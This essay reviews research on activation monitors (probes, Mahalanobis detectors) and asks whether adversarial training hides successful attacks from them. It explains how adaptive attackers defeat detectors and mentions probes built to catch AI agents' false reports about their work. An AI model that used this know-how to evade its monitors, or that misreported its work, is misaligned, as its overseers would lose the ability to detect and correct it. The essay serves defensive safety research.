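# Does adversarial robustness make attacks invisible to activation monitors?

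## What activation monitors measure and what adversarial training changes

An activation monitor is a program that reads a neural network's activations, the numbers the network computes while processing an input, and uses them to score the input as ordinary or suspicious. Adversarial training makes a network more resistant to attacks by training it on attacked inputs. Developers of large AI models now use both as safeguards, so it matters whether adversarial training weakens the monitors. Some attacks still succeed after adversarial training, and a monitor most needs to catch those. If adversarial training makes their activations look like those of harmless inputs, it reduces the number of successful attacks but prevents the monitor from detecting the rest.

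The usual way to monitor an AI agent is to have a second AI read its actions and written reasoning. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), reports from pre-release tests of models that several of the properties that make this possible are weakening. A monitor that reads activations does not depend on what a model writes, so it is an obvious fallback, provided it works on the inputs that matter.

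### Activations and two ways to score them

Each layer of a neural network takes a list of numbers from the layer before it and computes a new list, called its activations. The activations at one layer form a vector, h, which may have thousands of entries. A language model produces one such vector for every token (a word or piece of a word) in the text. An image classifier, near its output, produces one for the whole picture.

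The model computes h anyway, so a monitor adds very little computation. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2026) describes monitors that did about as well as a separate Gemini model reading the same prompts, with less than a ten-thousandth of the computation.

Their monitors are probes. A probe is a small classifier that someone trains on activations to recognize a named thing, such as a harmful request. This takes labeled examples of both harmful and harmless inputs. The simplest version, a linear probe, computes

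w·h + b

where w is a list of learned weights, one for each entry of h, and b is a learned constant. Geometrically, w is a direction. The score grows as h reaches further along that direction, and movement at right angles to it changes nothing. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, put the score through a sigmoid, a function that squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1, and read the result as a probability of harm. Since a language model yields a vector per token, the designer must also decide how to combine many scores into one. Kramár and colleagues average over the whole prompt in their simplest probe. Cunningham and colleagues average over a sliding window during training, so that one odd token cannot condemn a whole conversation. Either way, an alarm goes off when the combined score passes a threshold.

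An anomaly detector needs no examples of harm. Its designer fits it to normal activations only, and it flags whatever lies far from them. The difficulty is in the word "far", because normal activations vary a great deal in some directions and hardly at all in others. The squared Mahalanobis distance corrects for this:

(h − μ)ᵀΣ⁻¹(h − μ)

Here μ is the average normal activation and Σ is the covariance matrix, which records how widely normal activations spread in each direction and how the entries vary together. Multiplying by its inverse, Σ⁻¹, measures each displacement relative to the normal spread in that direction. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*, used this distance to flag abnormal and attacked images. They fitted a separate average for each of the network's classes, with one shared covariance,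 and measured the distance to the nearest class. *Why is the Mahalanobis Distance Effective for Anomaly Detection?* (2020) found that a version with no class information, like the formula above, works almost as well.

A two-dimensional example shows how the two monitors differ. Suppose that h has only two entries, which vary independently with mean zero on normal inputs, and that the variance is 4 along the first axis and 0.25 along the second. The points (2, 0) and (0, 2) are both two units from the center, but their squared Mahalanobis distances are 2²/4 = 1 and 2²/0.25 = 16. If normal activations follow a bell curve along each axis, about 61% of normal inputs have a larger Mahalanobis distance than (2, 0), and about one in 3,000 has a larger one than (0, 2). Now take a probe that points along the first axis, with w = (1, 0), b = 0 and an alarm threshold of 1.5.

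| Activation | Squared Mahalanobis distance | Anomaly detector | Probe score | Probe |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| (2, 0) | 1 | looks normal | 2 | flags it |
| (0, 2) | 16 | flags it | 0 | looks normal |

The probe misses harm that shows up in a direction its training examples did not cover, while the anomaly detector misses harm that stays within the usual range of variation, even in a direction a probe could have learned.

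Anomaly detectors and probes also raise different false alarms. An anomaly detector reacts to anything new, even if it is harmless. When the research group EleutherAI fitted detectors to a language model's activations on easy questions and tested them on hard ones, the change in difficulty alone shifted the activations on some datasets. Probes tend to react to inputs that superficially resemble what they were trained to detect. In *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026), probes for harmful requests flagged 29% to 42% of the harmless but harmful-sounding prompts in one test set.

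### Measuring how well a monitor works

Researchers usually report a monitor's AUROC, short for the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It has a simple meaning as a probability. Take a random attack with score S⁺ and a random normal input with score S⁻. Then, as Gao (2026), in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, writes it,

AUROC = Pr(S⁺ > S⁻) + ½ Pr(S⁺ = S⁻)

A monitor that guesses at random has an area under the ROC curve (AUROC) of 0.5, and a perfect one has an AUROC of 1. AUROC is convenient for comparing monitors because it doesn't require a threshold. But someone who runs a monitor has to pick a threshold and accept the false alarms it produces. Recall at a fixed false-positive rate describes that situation better. It is the share of attacks the monitor catches when the threshold is set to flag only, say, 1% of harmless inputs.

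The probe in the two-dimensional example looks much worse by this standard. With a threshold of 1.5, it would flag about 23% of normal inputs. Reducing that to 5% would require raising the threshold to about 3.3, and the probe would then miss (2, 0). The anomaly detector flags 5% of normal inputs at a threshold of about 6, and it still easily flags (0, 2).

Real monitors also show this gap between AUROC and recall at low false-positive rates. Zhang, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *AgentDecept*, trained a probe to detect false reports by AI agents about their own work. Its AUROC was 0.979, but it caught only 18.9% of the false reports at a false-positive rate of 1%, 56.8% at 2%, and all of them at 5%. AUROC averages over all harmless inputs, most of which are easy to tell from an attack, while recall at a low false-positive rate depends only on the few harmless inputs that look most suspicious.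 Gao tested a monitor that predicts whether an agent will carry out a malicious instruction planted in the material it reads. Its AUROC was 0.92, but at a threshold meant for 5% false alarms it caught none of the 38 unsafe cases. Both samples are small (Zhang and colleagues had 37 false reports, and Gao's 38 cases fell just short of the 40 set in advance as the minimum for a firm conclusion), but they are enough to show that a high AUROC doesn't guarantee a high catch rate.

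The false-positive rate also depends on what counts as one input. Zhang and colleagues count false alarms per agent turn but catches per run, and runs averaged 16 turns. Gao calculates that a monitor with a 5% chance of a false alarm at each of ten independent opportunities will raise at least one in 40% of harmless tasks. To certify with 95% confidence that a threshold keeps false alarms below 5%, a developer needs at least 59 independent harmless cases, and the guarantee covers only new cases of the same kind.

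### What adversarial training does

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately altered, often slightly, to make a model get it wrong. The classic case is a photograph that a classifier mislabels because of changes too small for a person to notice. The closest equivalent for a language model is a jailbreak, a prompt that gets the model to do something it was trained to refuse.

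Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, gave adversarial training its standard form. They begin by fixing a set S of changes the attacker may make. In their experiments, S contains every change that moves no pixel by more than a set amount. Training then aims at

min over θ of E[ max over δ in S of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

where θ stands for the network's parameters, x for an input, y for its correct label, δ for the attacker's change, and L for the loss, a number that measures how wrong the network's answer is. E is the average over the data. The inner part, the maximum, is the attacker's problem: find the allowed change that hurts the network most. The outer part, the minimum, is the trainer's: choose parameters so that even the worst change does little damage. In practice the two alternate. The training program attacks the current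 network, updates the parameters on the attacked inputs with their correct labels, and then attacks the updated network.

If the loss were small for every change in S, no allowed attack could succeed, but actual networks don't achieve this. Against the strongest attacks that Mądry and colleagues tried, their best networks were more than 89% accurate on handwritten digits but only 46% accurate on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. The other 54% includes both ordinary mistakes and successful attacks. Training against changes in S doesn't guarantee protection from attacks outside S, which use larger changes or changes of another kind.

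The formula rewards only correct answers, so any change to the activations h is a by-product. In *Rethinking Robust Contrastive Learning from the Adversarial Perspective*, Ghofrani, Yaghouti and Jamshidi (2023) used a similarity index to compare the activations that clean and attacked images produce in image classifiers. In ordinary networks, the two sets of activations were clearly different. After adversarial training they became very similar with all three learning methods studied, and greater similarity near the end of the network was associated with greater robustness.

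Most of this effect may be harmless, so it doesn't prove that robustness prevents monitors from detecting attacks. When an attack fails because the network processes the altered picture much as it would the original, the activations should look normal, and a monitor that doesn't flag them has missed nothing important. The comparison covers attacked images as a group, so it doesn't show whether the attacks that still succeed also produce normal-looking activations.

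The result does show a tension between two defenses, adversarial training and detection. *A General Framework For Detecting Anomalous Inputs to DNN Classifiers* (2020) explains that adversarial training is meant to make the classifier answer correctly under attack, while detection usually leaves the classifier unchanged and is meant to flag the attacked input. A detector relies on differences between attacked and normal inputs, and adversarial training tends to shrink those differences.

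Any further training can also change what a monitor measures. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* applied probes fitted to base models to later versions that had undergone distillation (training on another model's outputs) or instruction tuning. The direction that marked harmful requests had turned by up to 35 degrees. The old probes still ranked prompts about as well as before, though a threshold chosen on one dataset did not carry over to another. Neither kind of training was adversarial, but these results show why a fair comparison between an ordinary model and a robust one has to set the monitor's threshold separately for each.

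### Side effect or optimization

Discussions of this subject often confuse two questions. The first is whether making a model robust has the side effect of leaving attacks that look normal, even when nobody has tried to fool the monitor. The second is whether an attacker who knows about the monitor, or a training process that rewards low monitor scores, can produce normal-looking activations by optimizing for them.

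In the two-dimensional example, suppose that attacks on an ordinary model succeed by pushing activations to around (0, 2), and that adversarial training stops these attacks from working. The attacks that still work push activations to around (2, 0), where the anomaly detector doesn't flag them, even though nobody designed them to evade it. The probe along the first axis could still detect them, so an attack hidden from one monitor may be visible to another. An attacker who knows about the detector can deliberately search all the working attacks for one with a small distance, and may find one whether or not the model is robust.

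Evidence about the side effect of robustness is easy to confuse with evidence about optimization against a monitor. EleutherAI's Mahalanobis detector identified attacked images with an AUROC of about 0.8 on a standard classifier, but did no better than chance on a robust one. This result concerns the side effect, but it comes from a single exploratory comparison, and EleutherAI did not test whether the detector itself could withstand an attack. Kramár and colleagues report that their probes do not significantly reduce the success of adaptive attacks, which are designed with the defense in mind. Their result concerns optimization, and would be just as worrying if robustness had no side effect. Training can also optimize against a monitor, and researchers already train language models against probes on the models' own activations, as in *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing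 Monitorability* (2026).

The remedy depends on the cause. If monitors miss attacks as a side effect of adversarial training, a developer might fit a new monitor to the robust model, or look for a way to harden the model that leaves attacks visible. If monitors miss attacks because of optimization against them, a new monitor helps only until someone optimizes against it too.

There are three views on whether adversarial robustness hides attacks from activation monitors. The first is that it does, because easy attacks exploit quirks in how a network stores its features, perhaps superposition (the packing of more features than there are dimensions, so that their directions overlap), and training removes those quirks, leaving only attacks that closely resemble what they imitate. The second is that the underlying model's robustness makes little difference, because an adaptive attacker defeats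 any detector. The third is that robustness helps monitoring, because an attacker who has to fool a robust model and its monitor at the same time has fewer attacks to choose from.

*Learning to Separate Clusters of Adversarial Representations for Robust Adversarial Detection* (2020) provides some early support for this last view. Inside an ordinary classifier, the representations of attacked and normal images overlapped. After special training they formed separate clusters, even when the attacker knew of the detector. However, that training optimized directly for separation, and the objective of Mądry and colleagues has no term for it.

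## The case that robustness hides attacks

The argument that robustness hides attacks starts from the claim that adversarial inputs fool an ordinary network by setting off internal patterns that natural inputs seldom produce. Once adversarial training has removed the weaknesses behind those patterns, any attack that still works must use the features the network relies on for its correct answers. If the only way to make a robust classifier call a dog a cat is to give the picture real cat features, the activations will be roughly those of a cat, and an anomaly detector will have little to find. EleutherAI's chance-level result on a robust classifier fits this account, but the account comes from research on why adversarial examples exist.

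### Robust and non-robust features

*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019) argues that attackers exploit patterns that predict the right answer but that a small change can reverse. Many researchers had previously treated adversarial examples as aberrations caused by overfitting or by the large number of dimensions in an image.

They define a feature f as any function that turns an input x into a number, scaled to have mean zero and variance one. With two classes, labeled y = +1 and y = −1, a feature is useful if it agrees with the label on average:

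E[y·f(x)] ≥ ρ, for some ρ > 0

It is robustly useful if it still agrees after the attacker has made the worst change δ in the allowed set S:

E[min over δ in S of y·f(x + δ)] ≥ γ, for some γ > 0

A non-robust feature predicts the label on ordinary inputs, but an attacker can reverse its correlation with the label. Suppose the attacker can move any feature by up to 0.5. A feature that averages +0.9 for cats and −0.9 for dogs keeps a correlation of at least 0.4 with the label, so it is robust. A feature that averages +0.3 for cats and −0.3 for dogs is not, because the attacker can push its correlation down to −0.2, making it predict the wrong class. Ordinary training rewards anything that predicts the label, so the network learns both kinds. Adversarial training penalizes the network for relying on features that an attacker can reverse.

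To show that networks use non-robust features, Ilyas and colleagues trained one on pictures that look mislabeled. They altered each picture in CIFAR-10 slightly so that a standard classifier put it in a different class, then relabeled it with that class. A person might see a dog labeled "cat". They trained a new network on these pictures alone and tested it on unaltered pictures with correct labels. When they had picked the new classes at random, the network was right 63.3% of the time, compared with 10% for guessing and 95.3% for ordinary training. The network could not have learned to recognize real cats this way unless the slight changes contained something that real cats also have.

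Goh (2019), in *Robust Feature Leakage*, objected that this signal might be faint traces of robust features. Goh trained a linear classifier on ten provably robust features of the relabeled pictures and got 23.5% accuracy. Goh compares this with a total of 88%, which matches Ilyas and colleagues' result for a subset of ImageNet; their CIFAR-10 figure is 63.3%. Goh calls the estimate a weak lower bound because a nonlinear network might extract more.

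The objection fails against another version of the experiment, which assigns the new class from the old one by a fixed rule, so that every dog becomes, say, a "frog". The robust features of a dog survive the slight change and consistently point to the wrong answer, so a network that learned from them would do worse than guessing on real pictures. The network that Ilyas and colleagues trained this way scored 43.7%, while Goh's robust features scored 6.81%. In *Discussion and Author Responses*, Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2019) accepted that leakage can occur with random labels and explained that they had designed the fixed-rule version to control for it. Goh agreed that non-robust features plausibly account for most of the accuracy in that version.

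Ilyas and colleagues did not study detection, but their account suggests that a detector might find a mismatch between robust and non-robust features. An image of a dog altered to be classified as a cat keeps the robust features of a dog but gains the non-robust features of a cat, a combination that is presumably rare in natural images. A robust network that ignores non-robust features has no such mismatch in its activations.

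Their mathematical analysis suggests something similar. In a simplified problem, where the inputs of each class form a bell-shaped cloud, they prove that vulnerability comes from a mismatch between the plain distance that limits the attacker and the Mahalanobis distance. In the earlier two-dimensional example, the variances were 4 and 0.25. If the class averages differ equally along both axes, the best ordinary classifier gives the second axis 16 times the weight of the first, because the data vary so much less along it. The most damaging small change therefore runs almost entirely along the second axis, where Mahalanobis distance also grows fastest. Robust training makes the weights more equal, so the most damaging change turns toward the first axis, where a change of the same size looks more normal. The analysis concerns inputs, not activations, but it shows how one property of the data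 can make attacks on an ordinary classifier both effective and conspicuous.

Engstrom and colleagues also accept that some adversarial examples can be "bugs", weaknesses of a particular network that correspond to nothing useful in the data. Preetum Nakkiran, one of their critics, had constructed such attacks. They did not transfer to other networks, and new networks could not learn from them. An attack that exploits a bug need not add any feature of the class it imitates, so if bugs survive adversarial training, some of the attacks that still work may look unusual to an activation monitor.

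### What surviving attacks use

Attacks on robust image classifiers look different to people from attacks on ordinary ones. The review *Optimism in the Face of Adversity* (2020) describes the changes that fool ordinary classifiers as noise, whereas those that fool robust classifiers tend to show prominent features of the wrong class. A person may mistake the altered image for one of that class. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024) reports that images that fool state-of-the-art networks also fool people.

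*Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026) provides evidence for the other side. It concludes that a classifier can meet a set standard of robustness and still draw category boundaries that differ substantially from people's. The study covers only models built to withstand one kind of attack, small pixel changes to ImageNet pictures.

Human judgment is indirect evidence about a model's activations, because a picture that looks nothing like a cat to a person could still produce the activations typical of a cat picture.

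A more direct test is to check whether other networks react to the same change. Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, trained four more copies of each attacked network from different random starting points. Networks trained on the same data tend to learn the same predictive features, but a bug is usually specific to one network. An attack therefore uses features of the data if it shifts the copies' answers about as much as a real change of class would, and exploits a bug if the copies hardly react.

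On CIFAR-10, with changes of up to 8/255 of the brightness range per pixel, 36.6% of the successful attacks on a robust network shifted the copies less than a tenth as much as a real change of class would. On an ordinary network, only 0.2% did. At face value, this is the reverse of what the argument predicts. It is fairer, though, to compare attacks that do similar damage, because attacks of this size leave the ordinary network 0.7% accurate and the robust one 61.6% accurate.

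| Network | Largest change per pixel | Accuracy under attack | Successful attacks that barely move the copies |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary | 1/255 | 66.5% | 64.3% |
| Robust | 8/255 | 61.6% | 36.6% |
| Ordinary | 5/255 | 0.7% | 14.5% |
| Robust | 32/255 | 1.4% | 3.5% |

On this comparison, adversarial training shifts successful attacks toward features of the data, but not completely. At moderate strength, more than a third of surviving attacks seem to exploit bugs, so the claim that a surviving attack must use legitimate features is too strong.

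Crawford and colleagues did not test whether a monitor would detect those bugs, but they did find that bugs are fragile. For attacks designed not to affect the copies, ordinary distortions such as small rotations and crops restored the correct answer about 86% of the time. A defender could test for this fragility by distorting the input and running the network again, but a monitor that reads activations from a single run does not measure it.

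*Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (Springer, Mitchell and Kenyon, 2021) provides some further support for the argument. Attacks designed to fool a slightly robust network also fooled other networks more often than attacks designed for an ordinary network did. The effect was large when the attacker aimed at a particular wrong class. The advantage faded when the researchers used a more robust network to design the attacks. Attacks on slightly robust networks seem to rely on features that many networks share.

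### Superposition and interference

The distinction between robust and non-robust features is about patterns in the data and doesn't specify how a network stores them. A monitor reads only what the network stores. Gorton and Lewis (2025) propose in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* that superposition is a major cause of adversarial examples and may be the main one.

Suppose that a layer's activations are a sum of features,

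h = a₁f₁ + a₂f₂ + … + aₖfₖ

where fᵢ is the direction that stands for feature i, with length 1, and aᵢ is how active the feature is. Under superposition some of these directions overlap, so a later layer that reads feature j by computing fⱼ·h gets aⱼ plus some interference:

Σ over i ≠ j of aᵢ(fᵢ·fⱼ)

On natural inputs, few features are active at once, so the interference stays small, and the network can learn to subtract a constant that cancels most of it. An attacker can instead activate many features slightly. If feature i overlaps with the target by εᵢ and the attacker raises it by δᵢ, the reading of the target rises by Σδᵢεᵢ. Each term is negligible, but a few hundred of them can add up to far more than the constant cancels. This would explain why the changes that fool ordinary networks look like noise, since they combine many features that are related only by their overlap with the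 target.

Gorton and Lewis tested the idea on toy networks small enough for them to measure superposition exactly. Each network was trained to compress 100 features into 20 numbers and then reconstruct them. The networks pack in more features when the features are rarer in the data. Across 30 networks trained on data with different levels of feature rarity, vulnerability to attack generally rose with superposition, except for a dip where features pair off in opposite directions, which limits harmful interference. When they trained the networks on an equal mix of clean and attacked inputs, vulnerability and superposition both fell.

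In a closer comparison of one ordinary and one robust network, average interference between features was about twice as high in the ordinary network. There, a clean input activated few features, while an attacked input activated many interfering ones. In the robust network, clean and attacked inputs activated similarly few features. A monitor that counted active features would have had a signal in the ordinary network and almost none in the robust one.

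This is the closest the toy experiments come to the monitoring question, but it has the same gap as the comparison of clean and attacked images by Ghofrani, Yaghouti and Jamshidi. The attacks did less damage to the robust network, so its activations under attack may look normal only because the attacks mostly failed.

*Feature Purification* (2020) had earlier reached a similar conclusion by arguing that ordinary training leaves impurities in a network's weights. As *Revisiting the Relationship between Adversarial and Clean Training* (2025) restates the result, each hidden unit ends up with a large weight on one feature and a tiny weight on each of many others. The best attack exploits all the tiny weights together, so it is spread over many features. Adversarial training removes the impurities, and the remaining attacks involve fewer features and look more like actual images. Pictures of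 attacks on a ResNet-34 image classifier, before and after adversarial training, are consistent with this.

Elimadi (2026), in *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?*, used the same kind of toy network with 30 strong features, scaled by 6.0, and 70 weak ones, scaled by 0.2. The weak features stood for the non-robust features of Ilyas and colleagues. Adversarial training dropped exactly those 70 at all four levels of feature rarity tested, while ordinary training dropped none at two of the levels. On this account, a robust network has less superposition because it no longer stores the features that an attacker can easily reverse, and so has fewer features to pack.

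However, the design makes this result almost inevitable. The attacker may change the input by a tenth of its average length, or roughly 1 at these settings, while a weak feature never exceeds 0.2. The attacker can therefore overwrite any weak feature, and the network loses very little accuracy by ignoring it. The non-robust features in CIFAR-10 are much more useful, since a network trained to rely on them alone classified 43.7% of ordinary pictures correctly. Elimadi acknowledges that the toy setting only approximates the original distinction.

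### A worked example

A larger example, simple enough to solve by hand, shows why interference both strengthens an attack and makes it look abnormal. In this example, a network reads a target feature along a direction of length 1, and each of 400 other features, also of length 1, overlaps with it by 0.1. We assume that the parts of those 400 directions that are perpendicular to the target are also perpendicular to one another. (The full directions cannot be, because they all lean slightly toward the target.) The attacker can change the input's features by any amounts whose squares add up to at most 1.

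If the attacker changes the target feature by δ₀ and the others by δ₁ to δ₄₀₀, the network's reading of the target rises by

δ₀ + 0.1(δ₁ + … + δ₄₀₀)

The best attack changes each feature in proportion to its effect, which here means ten parts of the target feature to one part of each of the others. *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition* (Stevinson, Prieto et al., 2026) proves a general version of this rule for linear networks. In this example, the greatest possible rise is √(1 + 400 × 0.1²) = √5 ≈ 2.24. The target feature receives 20% of the squared length of the change, and unrelated features receive the other 80%. Since 99% of the squared length of each unrelated feature points away from the target, the attack leaves a residue of √(0.8 × 0.99) ≈ 0.89 off the target direction, which an anomaly detector could pick up.

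If the features don't overlap, changing the other features doesn't affect the target feature's reading, so the best attack adds the target feature itself. This raises the reading by 1 and leaves no residue, so the activations match those of an input that contains a little more of the target feature.

Whether a detector flags the residue depends on how much normal inputs vary. The 0.89 is spread over 400 directions, with about 0.045 in each. Suppose normal activations are independent and Gaussian in those directions, and a Mahalanobis detector on them flags 1% of normal inputs. If the standard deviation in each direction is 0.1, the detector catches about six attacks in ten. If it is 0.2, the detector catches about one in twenty. So a detector can miss even an attack that depends heavily on interference if normal activations vary enough.

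Adversarial training reduces overlap but doesn't eliminate it. In the two networks that Gorton and Lewis compared closely, interference was lower by about half. The table shows the effect of smaller overlaps in the worked example. Its last column assumes that the attacker needs to raise the target by exactly 1 and makes the smallest change that does so.

| Overlap with each of 400 features | Greatest rise in target | Share of squared length in unrelated features | Residue at greatest rise | Residue when target rises by 1 |
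| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.1 | 2.24 | 80% | 0.89 | 0.40 |
| 0.05 | 1.41 | 50% | 0.71 | 0.50 |
| 0.01 | 1.02 | 4% | 0.20 | 0.19 |
| 0 | 1 | 0% | 0 | 0 |

Halving the overlap from 0.1 to 0.05 increases the residue of an attack that raises the target by 1, because the attacker has to make a larger change to get the same effect. The residue shrinks only when the overlap becomes much smaller. In this example, moderate robustness makes a successful attack slightly more visible, and only high robustness hides it. The turning point depends on the number of features and the size of the overlaps, and nobody has measured which side of it real networks are on.

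### Beyond toy networks

The networks of Gorton and Lewis and of Elimadi reconstruct their inputs rather than classify them, so an attack on them cannot imitate a wrong class, which is what the argument about monitors concerns. Stevinson and colleagues come closer to testing that argument with small classifiers. Each input contains evidence for several classes, and the correct answer is the class with the most evidence. Because they know this rule, they can recompute the correct answer after every attack.

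When these classifiers had fewer dimensions than classes, attacks succeeded and closely matched those predicted from the overlaps. When they had a dimension for every class, none of 1,000 attempts succeeded at any strength tested. Any change that altered the network's answer also altered the correct answer. This is the clearest case of the monitoring argument, because an input changed enough for the network to answer B has actually become a B, so a monitor has no attack to catch.

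Stevinson and colleagues also trained image classifiers with a narrow layer just before the final step. In a CIFAR-10 classifier with only two dimensions for ten classes, the overlap between classes strongly predicted which unrelated classes an attack would disturb (a correlation of 0.89). With ten dimensions, the correlation fell to 0.16, and attacks disturbed the other classes very little. This fits the claim that less interference leaves fewer side effects for a monitor to detect. Stevinson and colleagues also expect attacks that exploit interference to fall outside the range of natural data, since natural inputs don't activate features in such combinations. But the ten-dimensional classifiers were still vulnerable, even though their classes hardly overlapped in the final layer. They conclude that superposition is sufficient for vulnerability but not necessary, and leave the effect of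 adversarial training on the arrangement of features to future work.

It is also unclear whether adversarial training reduces superposition in larger networks. Gorton and Lewis found indirect signs of a reduction in the image classifier ResNet-18. *Superposition as Lossy Compression* (2025) tested whether adversarial training always reduces superposition and found that it does not. In a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, the early layers stored fewer features after adversarial training, but the deeper layers stored many more. The increase was smaller in narrower versions of the network, which suggests that a network with spare capacity may respond to attacks by adding features. The increase is a problem for the argument because a monitor would most naturally read the deeper layers.

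The argument also covers only attacks that use changes in the set S. A network trained against small pixel changes may still depend on features that a rotation or a larger pixel change can reverse, and such an attack could produce odd activations even in a network that counts as robust. Robustness is also a matter of degree within S. Crawford and colleagues estimated the smallest pixel change that lets an attack work through features of the data. It averaged 1.3% of the brightness range for an ordinary CIFAR-10 network and 5.1% for a robust one. Adversarial training made those features about four times as hard to manipulate, but an attacker could still do it.

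The sharp distinction between robust and non-robust features is also open to question. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) tested whether non-robust features help networks trained by other methods, including some that need no labels. For the method that did worst with these features, accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 31% of what the same method achieved with natural images. The corresponding figure for robust features was 79%. Li and colleagues conclude that non-robust features are shortcuts tied to one way of training. If so, an attack that relies on them might well produce activations that a monitor would flag as unusual.

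Springer and colleagues reached nearly the opposite conclusion. They suspected that many non-robust features are fragments of robust ones, as the texture of a dog's nose is part of a dog. To test this, they used the mislabeled pictures of Ilyas and colleagues to train a network to rely on non-robust features alone, then tested it on pictures with only the robust features left. If the two kinds of feature were unrelated, the network could only have guessed. On CIFAR-10 it scored between 21% and 23%, where guessing gives 10%. With the fixed-rule labels, which control for Goh's leakage, it scored only 11% to 14%. The same control gave a clearer result on a nine-class subset of ImageNet, with scores of 22% to 24% where guessing gives 11%.

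Results from Crawford and colleagues also suggest that robust and non-robust features are hard to separate. Ilyas and colleagues had made a set of pictures that contained mainly the features a robust network uses, and had reported that ordinary training on them produced a fairly robust classifier. When Crawford and colleagues repeated this, the resulting network was only 2.0% accurate under attacks of up to 8/255, compared with 61.6% for an adversarially trained network. Its features had become fragile again, apparently because ordinary training had extracted non-robust features from the supposedly robust pictures.

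If non-robust features are often fragments of robust ones, an attack on an ordinary network also adds real features of the wrong class, but in smaller pieces. The resulting activations may then be less abnormal than the argument assumes, so adversarial training would have less abnormality to remove.

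## The case that an adaptive attacker defeats any detector

The argument from superposition and non-robust features concerns attackers who ignore the monitor and only want the model to give a wrong answer, so any trace they leave in its activations is accidental. The second view concerns an adaptive attacker, who looks for an attack that leaves no trace. On this view, the attacker will usually find one whether or not the model is robust.

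An adaptive attacker should be able to defeat a monitor because the monitor is also a classifier. Its score depends on the activations, which depend on the input, so it sorts inputs into ordinary and suspicious much as the model sorts them into cats and dogs. Developers want a monitor because neural networks fail on inputs designed to fool them. But a probe learns from examples, as the model did, and an anomaly detector measures distances between the model's own activations, so both should have the same weakness.

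The attacker has to fool two classifiers with a single change, and how much harder that is depends on how similar the changes that affect them are. Suppose that, for small changes, the model's answer depends on how far the input moves in one direction, the monitor's score depends on how far it moves in another, and the angle between the two directions is θ. The strongest change that leaves the monitor's score unchanged then has sin θ times the effect of the strongest change overall. At 60 degrees the attacker keeps 87% of the effect, and at 10 degrees only 17%. A CIFAR-10 picture consists of 3,072 numbers, and two random directions in a space that large are almost always nearly perpendicular, so a monitor with a random direction would barely weaken the attack. A good monitor's direction isn't random, but it protects the model only if it is close to the direction that changes the model's answer.

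### Ten detectors and the rules that followed

Carlini and Wagner tested this in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* (2017) and got attacks past ten detectors for image classifiers. The review *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* (2019) groups the detectors of that period by what they looked for. Some trained a second network to recognize attacks. One of these networks took the activations in the classifier's hidden layers as input, which makes it an early activation monitor. Other detectors relied on statistics, including one that used the observation that attacked images put unusual weight on the later principal components, the directions in which natural images vary least. Others randomly switched off parts of the classifier and checked whether its output changed, on the theory that outputs for natural images are stable.

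These properties were characteristic of the attacks in use at the time, whose designers had no reason to avoid them. Researchers had mistaken the properties for general features of adversarial examples. The principal-component detector is a good example, because it relied on the same kind of signal as the Mahalanobis distance. Attacks on ordinary classifiers tend to move inputs in directions where normal inputs vary little, but they don't have to. Carlini and Wagner concluded that properties intrinsic to adversarial examples are hard to find.

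Carlini and Wagner also distinguished three kinds of attacker. A zero-knowledge attacker knows the classifier but not that a detector exists. A limited-knowledge attacker knows how the detector works but not its learned parameters, and a perfect-knowledge attacker knows those too. Most published results had covered only the zero-knowledge case. They advised researchers to test detectors against strong attacks, to use more than the simple handwritten digits of the MNIST dataset, and to report false alarms as well as detected attacks.

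This led to adaptive evaluation, in which researchers test a defense with attacks designed specifically against it. By 2020 it was standard in research on adversarial examples, but it was easy to do badly. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) re-examined thirteen defenses of various kinds from leading machine-learning conferences. The designers of all thirteen had attempted an adaptive evaluation, but every defense still failed. No single strategy would have defeated them all, and the paper concluded that adaptive evaluation can't be automated. An adaptive evaluation can therefore show that a monitor is weak, but a failed attack doesn't prove that the monitor is strong, because the evaluator may have missed a better attack.

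### How recent detectors do

Detectors have not improved much against informed attackers since then. *Learning to Verify* (Vashagh and Razavi-Far, 2026) tests four standard detectors, each against an attack aimed at its own score. Two read only the classifier's output, either its highest class probability or an "energy" score that combines its scores for all classes. The other two read activations. One is a probe, and the other is a simplified Mahalanobis distance that ignores how activations vary together. The table gives the share of successful attacks that each detector accepted as normal when its threshold allowed about 5% false alarms. The last row is the paper's own detector.

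| Detector | CIFAR-10 | SVHN (house numbers) | STL-10 (photographs) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Highest class probability | 99.4% | 97.2% | 99.9% |
| Energy | 99.3% | 97.0% | 99.9% |
| Simplified Mahalanobis distance | 100% | 97.0% | 99.7% |
| Probe on activations | 98.0% | 98.6% | 100% |
| Trained verifier | 57.2% | 56.9% | 51.3% |

On CIFAR-10, the Mahalanobis detector had an AUROC of 0.0055, so in more than 99% of comparisons it scored an attacked image's activations as more normal than a clean image's. The classifiers had not been adversarially trained, so robustness did not help hide these attacks. This is the best evidence for the second view because it shows that an attacker who sets out to evade an activation monitor can make attacks on an ordinary model look entirely normal to it.

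The verifier in the last row does better because it also had adversarial training. It starts as a copy of the classifier and learns to correctly label pictures altered to fool both networks. After training, it raises an alarm when it assigns the classifier's answer a low probability. When Vashagh and Razavi-Far left out the adversarial training, the share of attacks the verifier accepted on CIFAR-10 rose from 54% to 99.8%.

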